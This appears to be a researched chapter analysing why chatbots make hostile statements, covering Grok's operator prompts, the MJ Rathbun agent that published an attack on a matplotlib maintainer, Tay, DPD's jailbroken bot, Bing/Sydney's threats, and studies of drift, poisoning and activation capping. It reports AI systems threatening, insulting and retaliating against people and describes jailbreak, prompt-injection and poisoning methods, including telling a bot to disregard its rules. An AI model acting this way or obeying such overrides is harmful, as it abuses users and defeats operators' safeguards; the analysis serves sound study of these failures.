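The closest outside evidence came from the *New York Times* in September 2025. According to The Decoder, reporters put 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, to Grok under system prompts that xAI had used on different dates. When asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, Grok declined to answer without neutral statistics under the 16 May prompt, but blamed the left under the 6 July prompt. By 11 July, the updates had moved its answers to the right on more than half of the questions. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion, according to FlowingData's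 *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). A version of Grok for businesses, which runs without these editorial instructions, gave much more neutral answers.

The test supports xAI's position that changing the prompt can quickly change what Grok says on a contentious subject, but it measured political slant rather than hostility. The reporters used dated system prompts, and the three deprecated lines had entered through a separate piece of code, so the test may not have included them. Nobody outside xAI appears to have reproduced the July posts, and doing so would now be difficult because xAI has discontinued Grok 3.

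When users later asked Grok 4 for its surname, it answered "MechaHitler". Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, quotes xAI's explanation that Grok 4 has no surname, so it searched the web for one and found the viral meme about Grok. The word came from a retrieved page, so the answer isn't evidence that the hostility was still in the model. xAI adjusted the prompt.

### An unauthorised edit and some authorised extremes

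Two months before the Hitler posts, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to questions about baseball, animals and taxes. Czopek writes that when one user asked whether a report of a pitcher's pay was accurate, Grok replied with a paragraph about attacks on white farmers and didn't mention baseball. xAI said on 15 May that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The edit took place at 3:15 am Pacific time. Many people suspected Musk but had no proof. xAI promised to publish its prompts and to stop employees from changing them without review.

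Most of these replies were not hostile, and the one about the pitcher noted that South African courts had called the genocide narrative "imagined". But they show the typical sign of operator instructions, which is the same topic appearing in many strangers' conversations. A rare output would not put one topic into thousands of unrelated conversations, and a jailbreak affects only the conversation of the user who attempts it. The repetition suggests a cause that the conversations share, and the system prompt is an obvious candidate.

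The unauthorised edit affected the model just as an authorised one would have, because the model cannot check who at the company wrote a line in its system prompt. An earlier case shows that even inside a company it can be unclear what counts as authorised. In February 2025, users found that Grok had instructions to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. An xAI engineer blamed an employee who had thought the change would help, and said that the company had reversed it.

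xAI also blamed the May edit for a reply in which Grok was "skeptical" that the Nazis had murdered six million Jews. This explanation is less convincing. An instruction about South Africa has no obvious bearing on the Holocaust, whereas Grok's reply complained specifically about figures cited by "mainstream sources". The instruction not to defer to mainstream authority, which xAI introduced at about that time, would account for the wording better.

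Companies sometimes intend their chatbots to produce extreme output. In August 2025 Grok's website exposed the prompts behind several of its personas, including a romantic anime character and a therapist. 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* found that xAI had told one persona to convince users of conspiracy theories, such as that "a secret global cabal" controls the world. Grok's animated companions included Bad Rudi, a foul-mouthed red panda that frequently insulted the user. If Bad Rudi calls someone an idiot, the model is doing what its developer intended, without any component failure or attack on the system.

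An adult who picks Bad Rudi has asked for abuse, and an invited insult falls outside the definition of a hostile statement. The output is hostile when the user is a child who picked the character because it is a cartoon panda, or when it threatens a real person, since neither asked for abuse. In those cases the operator's instructions are the cause, even if the product is working as intended.

### Olive's angry mother

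In February 2026, customers of Woolworths, an Australian supermarket chain, complained about its assistant Olive. One wrote on X that Olive had claimed to be a real person and told the customer's mother about memories of its own mother "and her angry voice". The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm involving AI, linked the behaviour to a recent upgrade that used Google's Gemini. This link made it seem that a language model had invented the memories.

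A Woolworths spokesperson said that an employee had written a number of Olive's responses about birthdays several years earlier, to help the assistant connect with customers, and that the company had now removed them (eNCA, *Australian supermarket giant reins in AI assistant claiming to be human*). *Woolworths AI agent rambled about its mother* (University of Sydney, 2026) suggests that when a customer entered something that looked like a date of birth, an old decision tree (a fixed set of if-then rules) probably matched it to a prewritten "fun fact".

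On this account, the operator was responsible for the words, but they came from a script, not from a model following instructions. A script is delivered as written, while an instruction leaves the model to choose the wording and can have effects its author never imagined. The two are easy to tell apart if enough customers keep records, because a script gives everyone the same sentences and a model usually varies them. Woolworths did not publish the script, so the new model may have added to an old line.

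Olive's remarks were not hostile either. The angry person was a mother in an anecdote, and Olive expressed no anger at the customer. The case is useful mainly because it shows that a strange remark doesn't necessarily come from a system's newest component.

### The agent that attacked a maintainer

The other case from that month did involve hostility towards a real person. MJ Rathbun, an AI agent (a program that uses language models to act with little supervision), submitted a code change to matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected the change because the project requires human involvement in new contributions and had reserved this task for beginners. The agent then published a post of about 1,100 words attacking him by name and, according to Willison (2026), linked to the post in its reply to the rejection.

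The person who ran the agent later came forward anonymously. Shambaugh's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* reproduces the disclosure and the agent's persona file, which works much like a system prompt. The file is known as a "soul" document in OpenClaw, the software behind the agent. It called the agent a "scientific programming God" and told it to have strong opinions, call things out and not let humans "bully or intimidate" it. It also told the agent not to be an asshole, under a heading that presented this as the only real rule.

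The file contains no order to attack anyone, and Shambaugh found no sign of a conventional jailbreak. But its instruction to push back would apply to a rejected contribution, and it has only one general rule against being unpleasant, alongside several vivid lines that encourage the opposite. If the disclosure is genuine, this is a good example of an operator inviting hostility without foreseeing it.

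The operator's other messages removed a further check. When the agent reported a comment on its work, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication, and said that the advice to "act more professional" came only afterwards. Taken literally, one sentence of the disclosure is an admission that the operator told the agent what to say, but it comes between two denials and is probably missing a "not".

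Shambaugh's analysis of the agent's public activity gives some independent support. The agent worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours and published the attack 8 hours into that period. A person could not easily have kept this up by hand, but could still have given an order at the start. Shambaugh, who was the target of the attack, estimates a 75% probability that the agent acted without direction, 20% that the operator directed or approved the attack, and 5% that a human was posing as an AI.

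It is also unclear who wrote the file. OpenClaw's default version includes text that invites the agent to revise it, and the operator could not say when the line "Don't stand down" had appeared. Spelling mistakes such as "Your a scientific programming God" suggest that a person wrote some of it, while other lines read like AI writing. The agent had also spent time on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and may have picked up attitudes there. If the agent added the combative lines itself, the model was following instructions that no operator had written. The lines would affect the next reply in the same way whoever wrote them, but the operator would have to lock the file as well as delete them, because the agent could otherwise write more.

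Shambaugh calls the attack a case of misaligned AI behaviour. He points out that ChatGPT and Claude would refuse to write such a post if someone asked for it on their websites. That comparison is not quite fair, because the agent may never have been asked to attack anyone, only encouraged to stand its ground. A fair test would give the same model the persona file and the rejection, then repeat this with a neutral file. The operator had been switching between models from several providers, and nobody has established which model wrote the post.

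## Jailbreaks, planted instructions and poisoned data

People outside the operating company can also cause a hostile statement. A user can jailbreak the system through the chat. A third party can attempt a prompt injection by planting instructions in a web page or email that the system reads. Someone can also tamper with the data that the system learns from or repeats, which is called data poisoning. The difference matters for blame because a user who jailbreaks a system has usually sought the hostile reply, whereas the target of a prompt injection may only have asked for a summary of a web page.

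### Who interferes, and where

Official definitions differ slightly from the ones given so far. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines a jailbreak as an attack by the system's main user "intended to circumvent restrictions placed on model outputs". Because the definition depends on intent, a user who provokes a hostile reply by accident has not jailbroken the chatbot. NIST uses "prompt injection" more broadly, for any attack that exploits the way software joins untrusted text to the operator's prompt. A user's own attempt to override the operator can count, so a company that blames a prompt injection may mean that the customer did it. NIST calls an attack by a third party "indirect" prompt injection.

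The taxonomy gives two general reasons why jailbreaks succeed. First, training rewards a model both for following users' instructions and for refusing some of them, and an attacker looks for a request where the tendency to follow instructions is stronger. Second, safety training covers a narrower range of inputs than the rest of training, so a model may understand a request in a form that it never learned to refuse.

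NIST uses "data poisoning" to mean that an attacker controls part of the training data. Developers collect text from too many places to verify all of it easily, and attackers can also tamper with the human ratings used in post-training. Poisoning can create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular word or pattern. In October 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, said its work with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute suggested that such attacks may be easier than previously believed. People also use "poisoned" more loosely for material that a system looks up and repeats without being trained on it. Grok 4 took its surname "MechaHitler" from a page it had looked up, though possibly nobody planted the meme to influence it.

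In terms of the refund example, all of these can raise the score of an insult. A jailbreak or a prompt injection does so through the context and leaves the model's parameters alone, so the effect normally ends with the conversation, unless the software saves the text to memory. Poisoned training data change the parameters. The higher score is then present for every user, or for every user whose message contains the trigger. (Someone who hijacks a device and speaks through its loudspeaker has bypassed the model altogether.)

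### Tay

Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot for Americans aged 18 to 24, on Twitter in March 2016. According to the company's account, reproduced in the AI Incident Database, Tay was meant for entertainment, and Microsoft had built in filters, run user studies and stress-tested it. The company said it chose Twitter to reach a very large group of users because it expected Tay to improve with more interaction. It said that within the first 24 hours, a "coordinated attack by a subset of people" exploited a vulnerability.

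Tay's tweets included racism and Holocaust denial. According to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*, Microsoft suspended the account within 16 hours of Tay's release, after more than 96,000 tweets. That is about 100 a minute, too many for staff to read before they appeared. Peter Lee, Microsoft's head of research, apologised and accepted "full responsibility for not seeing this possibility ahead of time".

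Lee did not explain how the attack worked. PCWorld reported that many people believed Tay would repeat a phrase when a user asked it to, and would also learn the phrase and add it to its vocabulary. Repeating a phrase puts a user's hateful words on Tay's account, but it need not change the system. If Tay also learned the words, it could later send them to people who had not asked for them.

Tay's abuse counts as poisoning in NIST's sense only where Tay had learned it from users, rather than merely repeating their words. Vassilev and colleagues call Tay the first real-world example of a poisoning attack and point out that user interactions updated it in real time. They may well be right, but Microsoft's account does not make clear how much of the abuse was learned and how much was repeated. The best evidence of learning would be hateful replies to users who had not supplied the phrase, but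 the public tweets are an imperfect record. Microsoft deleted the inflammatory ones, and Abby Ohlheiser of the *Washington Post* suspected, from a set of almost identical replies, that staff had begun to influence or edit Tay's posts, according to the AI Incident Database's article on Tay.

One press report in the AI Incident Database took the apology to mean that Tay's views came from "nurture, not nature", which blames Twitter's users. But Microsoft had chosen to let strangers teach the bot. Abusing a public bot that repeats whatever people dictate takes very little skill, and if the bot also learns from what they dictate, it repeats the abuse to other users. Vassilev and colleagues make a similar point about online learning, in which a system keeps updating after release. Attackers can count on their material getting into such a system. Madhumita Murgia of the *Telegraph* called Tay "a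 public relations disaster" and suggested that Microsoft would present it as a well-meaning experiment. Microsoft's claim of a coordinated attack may be entirely accurate, but the design would still have made the attack easy.

### DPD's swearing chatbot

In January 2024 Ashley Beauchamp, a musician in London, tried to trace a missing parcel through the chatbot of the delivery company DPD. *AI chatbot calls itself ‘useless,’ writes elaborate poem about its shortcomings* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024) reports that the bot could not connect him with a person, so he asked it for a joke and then for a poem about a useless chatbot. The poem ended with everyone rejoicing that DPD's chatbot had been shut down. The BBC's *DPD error caused chatbot to swear at customer* reports that when Beauchamp asked the bot to recommend better firms and "exaggerate and be over the top in your hatred", it called DPD the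 worst delivery firm in the world. The bot had said it was not allowed to swear, but when Beauchamp told it to swear in future and disregard any rules, it agreed with an enthusiastic expletive.

One of his posts had 800,000 views within 24 hours. DPD said that "an error occurred after a system update yesterday" and switched off the AI part of the chat.

Strictly speaking, none of this was a hostile statement. The chatbot swore as an exclamation, and it insulted DPD because Beauchamp asked it to. The case is more useful for testing what counts as a jailbreak. Fox Business' *DPD AI error causes chatbot to swear* wrote that Beauchamp had "exploited" the chatbot. The Decoder's *DPD is the "worst delivery firm in the world"* disagreed, saying that he didn't need to trick it because he could simply ask, and that DPD had apparently added a language model without any safeguards.

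Whether Beauchamp jailbroke the DPD chatbot depends on the request. He got the poem by simply asking for it. A customer service bot should probably have declined, but nothing suggests that he was trying to get around a rule, and DPD may not have had one about poems. If that counted as a jailbreak, so would every request that a system ought to refuse, and a failure to refuse could never count against the system.

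The swearing, by contrast, was the result of a jailbreak, though a very weak one. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, the bot had mentioned the rule, and Beauchamp told it to ignore rules. That fits NIST's definition, which requires a purpose but not skill.

DPD's explanation is compatible with this. An update could have removed a restriction, allowing a request that would have failed the day before. But DPD did not say what the error was. It said that it had run an AI element in the chat successfully for years. The Decoder notes that DPD's chatbot dates from 2019, when models able to write free answers were not yet common in such products, and suspects that DPD was experimenting with a new model. If so, the "error" may have been the decision to launch the new model without adequate restrictions, rather than a broken component. DPD could have tested its explanation by sending Beauchamp's messages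 to the previous version.

Incident records mostly repeat the company's explanation. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 631* says that the chatbot "appeared to malfunction" after the update. The OECD's *DPD AI Chatbot Disabled After Swearing and Criticism* (2024), an AI-generated entry, also attributes the output to a malfunction but notes that Beauchamp "tested the bot's limits".

### Does provocation clear the system?

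A company that finds a provocation in its logs may conclude that its system is sound. The conclusion needs two premises:

1. The hostile reply depended on the provocation, so that ordinary users would not have received one.
2. A system that is hostile only when someone provokes it has no defect that its makers should correct.

The first premise is a factual claim, and a provocation in the log does not prove it. To test it, the company would have to send the same model ordinary versions of the request many times and see whether the hostility disappears.

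The second premise is harder to defend. Some users will provoke any product open to the public, so the product has to be able to cope with provocation. Suppose that a chatbot holds a million conversations a day and that in one of every thousand the user tries to make it abusive. If it resists 99% of those 1,000 attempts, it still produces ten abusive conversations a day. DPD also had a recent warning. The BBC notes that a month earlier a car dealership's chatbot had agreed to sell a Chevrolet for one dollar. By this standard, Musk admitted a defect when he complained that Grok was too compliant with users.

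Courts and tribunals may also be unsympathetic to a company that disowns its chatbot. As the University of Sydney recounts, Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a bereavement refund after buying a full-price ticket. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and held the airline responsible for the chatbot's outputs. The ruling makes it hard for a company to disclaim what its chatbot says, but it doesn't settle who is responsible for a jailbroken reply, because Moffatt had done nothing to provoke the error.

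A good reply to the demand that a public chatbot withstand provocation is that no known system withstands all of it. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, says that the institute's testers found a universal jailbreak, one that works across a range of forbidden requests to one model, for every system they tested. In February 2026 the institute announced an automated method that finds universal jailbreaks even against the best-defended systems. Persistence also helps the attacker. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, a user who makes 100 attempts succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. If any successful jailbreak proved a system defective, every chatbot in use would count as defective.

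This reply rules out perfection as a standard, but it does not establish the second premise, because systems differ greatly in how much effort an attacker needs. The institute ran two of its tests on leading systems released six months apart. Experts needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known weakness in the first system, and more than seven hours to develop a new attack on the second. Both tests concerned biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended areas, so they do not show how long it would take to make a current chatbot insult someone. Outside that area, the institute often found jailbreaks much more easily, and models answered some malicious requests without a jailbreak.

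The institute attributes the differences mostly to how much developers invest in their defences. A model's general ability explained only about 10% of the variation in its resistance to attack.

How much effort the user needed seems a better basis for judging an incident than whether the user provoked it. If an expert needed seven hours to extract a threat, the incident is weak evidence of what ordinary customers will see, and the company has a reasonable defence. Beauchamp, who had no special method, wrote that he had "an entertaining 10 minutes" with DPD's chatbot. The audience also matters, because an insult in a private chat reaches the person who asked for it, whereas Tay's tweets were public immediately.

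### What a log shows and a screenshot hides

Investigators can often use the operator's log to tell these kinds of interference apart, provided it records the whole context and not just the visible chat. Poisoned training data are the exception, because the conversation may look ordinary.

| Interference | Traces in the operator's records | What a screenshot usually hides |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | The user's messages, uploaded files and stored memory; repeated or reworded attempts; similar messages from other accounts | Earlier turns, failed attempts and other sessions |
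| Prompt injection | The full text of the page, email or file that the system read, with its source and the time of retrieval | The planted text itself, and often the fact that the system read anything |
| Poisoned training data | The model version, and the same odd behaviour in unconnected conversations, perhaps after one trigger; the poisoned examples are in the developer's training data | Everything except the output and possibly the trigger |
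| Poisoned material that the system repeats | The retrieved passage, with wording that matches the reply | The source of the wording |

The failed attempts matter most for judging whether the user provoked the abusive reply, because a screenshot looks the same whether the user got the reply on the first try or the hundredth. For prompt injection, it matters when the chatbot retrieved the page, because the page's owner can change it afterwards and an investigator who visits a week later may find nothing unusual.

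A screenshot of a chatbot exchange can be more reliable than the user's memory of it. The Blaze quotes Beauchamp as asking for a poem about a useless chatbot "for a parcel delivery firm". In IBTimes UK's *DPD Disables AI Chatbot After It Swears*, he recalls asking only about a chatbot that couldn't do anything. In the first version his request pointed the bot towards DPD, while in the second the bot targeted DPD without any prompting from him.

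## Hostility that builds up in a long conversation

A chatbot can become hostile even when nobody is trying to make it so. Suppose the customer with the late refund writes to the shop's chatbot for the sixth time. She is angry, and its answers have been getting curter. If the chatbot then tells her to stop wasting its time, the likely cause is drift, which means that it has gradually moved away from its trained assistant persona during one conversation without the user intending it.

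Drift differs from a jailbreak in the user's intent. The customer wants her money and isn't trying to get around the chatbot's rules, but a patient attacker can exploit the same weakness. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) reports some conversations that users escalated on purpose over many turns and others that went wrong simply because of their subject. A transcript may not show whether the user intended the escalation.

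Nothing is broken when a conversation drifts, so drift is not a component fault either. Hostile words may also have become quite likely by late in the conversation, so they are not a rare output.

### Why anger in the context makes more of it likely

To predict the next line of a text, a model has to pick up what kind of text it is, and each turn is evidence. One sharp message might come from a civil exchange on a bad day, but five in a row rarely do. Suppose that O₀ is the odds at the outset that a conversation is a quarrel, and that an angry message is L times as common in quarrels as in civil exchanges. After n angry messages the odds are

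O_n = O₀ × L^n

If the starting odds of a quarrel (O₀) are 1 to 1,000 and each angry message multiplies them by 5 (L), the odds are still only 1 to 8 after three angry messages but about 3 to 1 after five. The numbers are invented, and a language model does not literally do this calculation, but they show how a conversation can seem stable for several turns and then change quickly.

The chatbot's earlier replies also influence what it says next, so one curt answer can lead to more even if the user calms down. Despair can build up in the same way, since a chatbot that has apologised abjectly three times will probably do it again.

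Post-training works against this, and drift happens when that training is too weak for the conversation.

### Bing Chat in February 2023

Microsoft announced a new version of its search engine Bing, with a built-in chatbot, on 7 February 2023, according to the timeline in Willison's *Notes from Bing Chat* (2024). The chatbot ran on a model from OpenAI and often called itself Sydney, its code name during development. Users soon posted screenshots of its threats.

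Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, collected many of Bing Chat's hostile replies in *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned* (2023). When Bing found out that one user had published its rules on Twitter, it told him, "My rules are more important than not harming you." When another user asked where *Avatar 2* was showing nearby, Bing insisted that the year was 2022, said that the user's phone might have a virus and complained, "You have not been a good user." It told someone else that it did not care whether they were dead or alive. *Bing's threats are a warning shot* quotes another reply, which it attributes to *TIME*: "I can blackmail you, I can threaten you, I can hack you".

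In the best-known conversation, which was not a quarrel, *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose talked to Bing's chatbot, Sydney, for more than two hours about its rules, its creators and its secret desire to be human. Hot Air's *Bing's chatbot is really scary* (2023) reproduces an account in which Sydney then declared "out of nowhere" that it loved him, and kept returning to the subject when he tried to change it.

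On 15 February, Microsoft wrote in *The new Bing & Edge* that sessions of 15 or more questions could make Bing repetitive or provoke replies outside its "designed tone". It explained that very long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes reflected the tone of the person asking. Microsoft thought most users would never see this, because it took a lot of prompting.

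Two days later, Microsoft limited chats to five turns per session and 50 per day, where a turn is one question and one reply. After five turns, Bing would prompt the user to start a new topic with an empty context. The company said most people found their answers within five turns and only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft is Slowly Bringing Bing Chat Back* reports that Microsoft had eased the limits to six turns per session and 60 per day by the following Tuesday.

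Microsoft's explanation fits Roose's conversation well, at least in its length. It fits the *Avatar* exchange badly, because a request for cinema times has no hostile tone for the chatbot to reflect. Engadget's *Microsoft explains Bing's bizarre AI chat behavior* describes Bing calling a user "unreasonable and stubborn" for telling it that it was wrong, which is a correction rather than an insult, so the chatbot seems to have started some of these quarrels itself. The threat over the published rules also depended on what Bing had learned about the user, which suggests that retrieved text contributed as well as the length of the chat. Microsoft's two posts do not give the rate of hostile replies in short or long sessions, so they do not show how much of the problem was due to length.

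### Misalignment or imitation?

Hubinger based his case for misalignment on a comparison with ChatGPT, which also ran on an OpenAI model. Many of Bing's failures looked new or worse to him, and he was surprised at how bad the fine-tuning seemed. He also raised a "scary hypothesis" that Bing might run on a larger model than ChatGPT, and that failures of this kind might be harder to remove from larger models. A study he had co-written at Anthropic provided some evidence for the second part. He said he could not be certain that every screenshot was real, but he thought the style would be hard for a person to fake.

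Others put more weight on imitation. In *What does Bing Chat tell us about AI risk?*, Holden Karnofsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, gave a yes-and-no answer on whether Bing's behaviour was an early sign of those risks. He had no access to the chatbot and relied on articles and tweets, but his best guess was that it was acting out a kind of story it had seen before. Many stories feature a captive AI that resents its makers, and a user who asks a chatbot about its secret desires is more or less starting one.

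In the discussion under *Bing Chat is blatantly aggressively misaligned*, the commenter Gwern proposed a different explanation for the contrast with ChatGPT. He suggested that Microsoft had trained an early version of GPT-4 on sample dialogues but skipped the training on human ratings that ChatGPT had received, and he later wrote that this had been confirmed. He also quoted a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had warned Microsoft before the launch that the model needed more training. Mikhail Parakhin, a Microsoft executive, said that Sydney had run in several markets for a year without such a complaint. This is weak reassurance, because he also said that the chatbot had started out on a different model.

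If Gwern was right that Bing's model had not received full post-training, the hypothesis that post-training fails on larger models loses much of its support. This does not do much to weaken the claim that the model was misaligned, because a partly trained model that readily treats a correction as an attack still has a disposition its developers did not intend.

The two camps were partly addressing different questions, because imitation describes how the model produces a threat, while misalignment is a claim about how readily it does so and in which conversations. One commenter objected that the Anthropic study had only examined models playing an "Assistant" character, so it did not show that larger models were hostile in themselves. Another replied that Sydney was also supposed to be an assistant character, so the study did not need to show more than that. The reply seems right as far as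 users are concerned, because the company presents them with the character.

The screenshots suggest that both sides were partly right. Imitation of the context explains why a quarrel got worse once it had begun, but not why unconnected users, some of whom had asked for something ordinary, met the same touchy character. As with Grok, that points to something the conversations shared, either the model or the operator's text. Screenshots come from the worst conversations, though, so they don't show how common the character was.

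Bing could search the web, so the chatbot could read articles about its own outbursts as Sydney. Gwern expected later models to learn the Sydney character from the same articles. Drift ends when the user opens a new chat, but a web search can bring a famous persona back into the context, as happened with "MechaHitler" and Grok 4.

### Parking quarrels fed to ChatGPT

Vittorio Tantucci and Jonathan Culpeper, linguists at Lancaster University, tested the build-up of hostility using five real disputes over parking spaces that people had filmed and put on YouTube. In *Can ChatGPT reciprocate impoliteness?* (*Journal of Pragmatics*, 2026), they gave ChatGPT everything the people had said so far at each step and asked for "the most plausible response by Xn to Yn", where the letters stood for speakers and the numbers for turns. After each reply, they asked ChatGPT to explain its choice.

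The paper gives the version as "ChatGPT 4.0 (1.2025.203)". The number in brackets looks like an app release number, so the exact model is uncertain. ChatGPT had already reached version 5 when the linguists were writing, and their results may not hold for later models.

They scored each turn for rudeness:

score = 2 × (insulting formulas) + (rude words) + (1 if it targets "you") + (scaled length)

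A shout of "Idiot!" scores 3 before the adjustment for length, with 2 points for the formula and 1 for the word. Adding "you" and a swear word raises the score to 5.

ChatGPT's turns scored about half a point lower for rudeness than the people's. It often replaced open abuse with sarcasm or another implied insult, which appeared in 27% of its turns and 9% of the human ones. But its rudeness score rose by about 0.08 per turn. (The printed credible interval, 0.1 to 0.14, does not contain this estimate, so the lower bound is probably a misprint for 0.01.) In one dispute its lines escalated to "you speccy little gobshite" and then to a threat to key the other man's car. Occasionally it was ruder than the original speaker. One driver had said "Excuse me" and "Could you move please?", but in ChatGPT's version the driver told the others to get a grip.

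Lancaster University announced in *AI can give as good as it gets ... or better* that AI systems "can learn to seek revenge". In Euronews (2026), Tantucci said that AI could escalate when humans did, "effectively overruling" its moral safeguards. The experiment doesn't support such strong claims. Nobody insulted ChatGPT, so it had nothing to avenge. It was writing lines for people in a car park, and its explanations suggest that it treated the task that way. In one explanation, it considered that speaker C could escalate or justify himself. A threat from one character to another in a requested dialogue is not a hostile statement to the user.

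Tantucci and Culpeper point out that they asked ChatGPT only to respond to each turn, never to reproduce the original conversations. But the most plausible reply by an angry man in a car park is an angry one, so a model that always answered politely would have done the task badly. At some points ChatGPT asked for confirmation that the work was academic and not meant to cause harm. Dan McIntyre, who had co-written a study for the same journal on whether ChatGPT can recognise impoliteness, also thought that specific conditions might have induced the results, according to Digital Today's *ChatGPT can escalate when fed arguments even threatens to scratch your car*.

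The increase is also smaller than the quoted threats suggest, since the formula awards one point for a single rude word. Human disputes of this kind tend to get ruder as they go on, and ChatGPT roughly matched the rudeness of each turn it answered, so its score would have risen even if only the latest turn affected it. The study is fair evidence that a model follows the tone of its context when it speaks for a character. Someone would have to insult the assistant and let it answer as itself to find out whether it would become hostile to a customer.

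### Despair under repeated rejection

*Gemma Needs Help* (Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders, 2026), a study of Google's Gemma models, came closer to that test, although its subject was distress. The researchers gave chatbots a task and rejected every answer. Some tasks were number puzzles with no solution. Most rejections were neutral, such as "No, that's not right. Try again", but in one set they were aggressive, disappointed or sarcastic. Another AI model scored each reply for frustration from 0 to 10, with 5 or more counting as high.

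Over eight turns of neutral rejection, the average score of the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 rose from 1.5 to 5.5. More than 70% of these conversations reached a high score, compared with less than 1% for every model outside Google's Gemma and Gemini families. With ordinary requests from real chats, no model scored high before the third turn, so a test of only one or two turns would have found no high scores.

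Gemma mostly reproached itself. It apologised for its "absolutely abysmal performance" and, in extreme cases, broke down into capitals and strings of sad faces. In a separate test, where another AI probed the models with dismissals and threats, Gemma showed the most fear, depression and frustration, but not the most anger. So negative emotion can build up without leading to hostility towards the user. The reply closest to hostility came from Gemini Flash, which said it would no longer respond to messages saying "Wrong" or "Incorrect". A similar build-up may have preceded Yuanbao's insults.

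Post-training seems to have made Gemma more prone to frustration. Soligo and colleagues had models continue replies that were still calm. Gemma's chat version introduced high frustration in 6% of its continuations, compared with 2% for the same model before post-training. The chat versions of two other model families, Qwen and OLMo, introduced it in none of theirs.

To reduce the frustration, the researchers trained the model on only 280 pairs of answers to number puzzles, each with a calm answer and a frustrated one. They used direct preference optimisation, which makes the preferred answer in each pair, here the calm one, more likely relative to the other. High-frustration replies fell from 35% to 0.3% on average across all the tests, including those without puzzles, and scores in mathematics and reasoning did not drop. Simpler remedies were less effective. Reassuring prompts still left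 10.5% of replies with a high frustration score in three-turn conversations, and training on calm answers alone did not help.

The repair is better at preventing a spiral than at stopping one that has already started. When the researchers made the repaired model continue a reply that was already desperate, 38% of its continuations still scored high. No model they tested recovered consistently from such a start.

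### Measuring drift inside the model

All the evidence so far comes from reading replies. Lu and colleagues instead looked for drift in activations, the numbers that a model computes internally as it writes. They used Gemma 2, Qwen 3 and Llama 3.3, whose parameters are public.

They had each model play 275 roles, such as a consultant, a jester and a ghost. Each role had five system prompts, and under each prompt the model answered the same 240 questions, which makes 1,200 answers per role. After discarding answers that were out of character, the researchers averaged the activations for each role. The main difference between the averages was the same in all three models. Reviewers and consultants were at one end, bards and ghosts at the other, and the model's default persona was close to the consultants' extreme. The Assistant Axis is the direction given by

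v = (average for the default persona) − (average over the roles)

The model's position is how far its activations reach along v. A low value means that it has moved away from the Assistant.

The researchers had other AI models play the user for up to 15 turns to see which conversations cause such a move. Requests for help with code or writing barely moved the models. Therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about the nature of AI moved all three a long way. Messages that pressed the model to reflect on itself had a particularly strong effect. Roose had spent much of his two hours asking Sydney about its rules and its stated wish to be human.

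The user's latest message explained between 53% and 77% of the variation in the model's next position, but only about 10% of the variation in how far it moved from its previous one. Much of the drift may therefore come from the conversation gradually reaching messages that would have had a strong effect earlier too, rather than from a steady build-up in the model. If so, an ordinary request should bring the model back. In one example, Qwen was playing a dealer in inside information, and after several practical questions it returned to its usual range and began refusing some harmful requests. Changing the subject did not stop Sydney's declarations of love, however.

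A model can be far from the Assistant without being hostile. The angel and demon roles are about equally far away, but a model playing the demon gives harmful answers more often. Across all the roles, distance correlated only moderately with harmful answers (0.39 to 0.52). Models close to the Assistant end very rarely gave harmful answers.

The researchers then limited the movement, a method they call activation capping. At several layers of the model, they replaced the activations h with

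h − v × min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

where ⟨h, v⟩ is the position along the axis and τ is the lowest value allowed. Suppose that v has length 1 and τ is 10. At position 13 the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. At position 6 it is −4, so the formula adds 4v and moves the model back to 10.

Capping cut harmful replies by nearly 60% without lowering performance on four tests of ability. However, that figure comes from jailbreaks that assign the model a harmful persona, not from natural drift. These jailbreaks originally succeeded in 65% to 89% of attempts, depending on the model, so at least a quarter of attempts probably still succeeded with capping.

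The only evidence on natural drift comes from case studies. In one, Llama told a simulated user that it had never met anyone like them and later endorsed their wish to leave the world behind. With capping, it identified the same messages as signs of serious distress. The researchers replayed the user's messages word for word, whereas a real person would have reacted to the calmer answers. None of the case studies involved a quarrel, so it is unknown whether capping would stop a chatbot from insulting an angry customer.

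## Misalignment and what a threat reveals about a model

A chatbot that has drifted into hostility usually becomes civil again when the user opens a new chat, but a misaligned chatbot doesn't, because its unintended disposition is stored in the model's parameters.

Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, give Google DeepMind's version of the definition, which depends on who, if anyone, means harm. In misuse, the user instructs the system to cause harm against the developer's intent. In misalignment, the system "knowingly" causes harm that the developer did not intend. In a mistake, the system causes harm without knowing that it will. (They add structural risks, in which many people, organisations or systems interact badly and no single one is at fault.)

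The paper concerns severe harm from very capable systems, but its distinctions also apply to insults. A user who orders a chatbot to abuse a neighbour is misusing it. If a chatbot uses a word that is a slur only in the customer's dialect, because its model never learned that the word is offensive there, it has made a mistake. If it calls a customer an idiot for asking about a late refund, misalignment is a possible cause.

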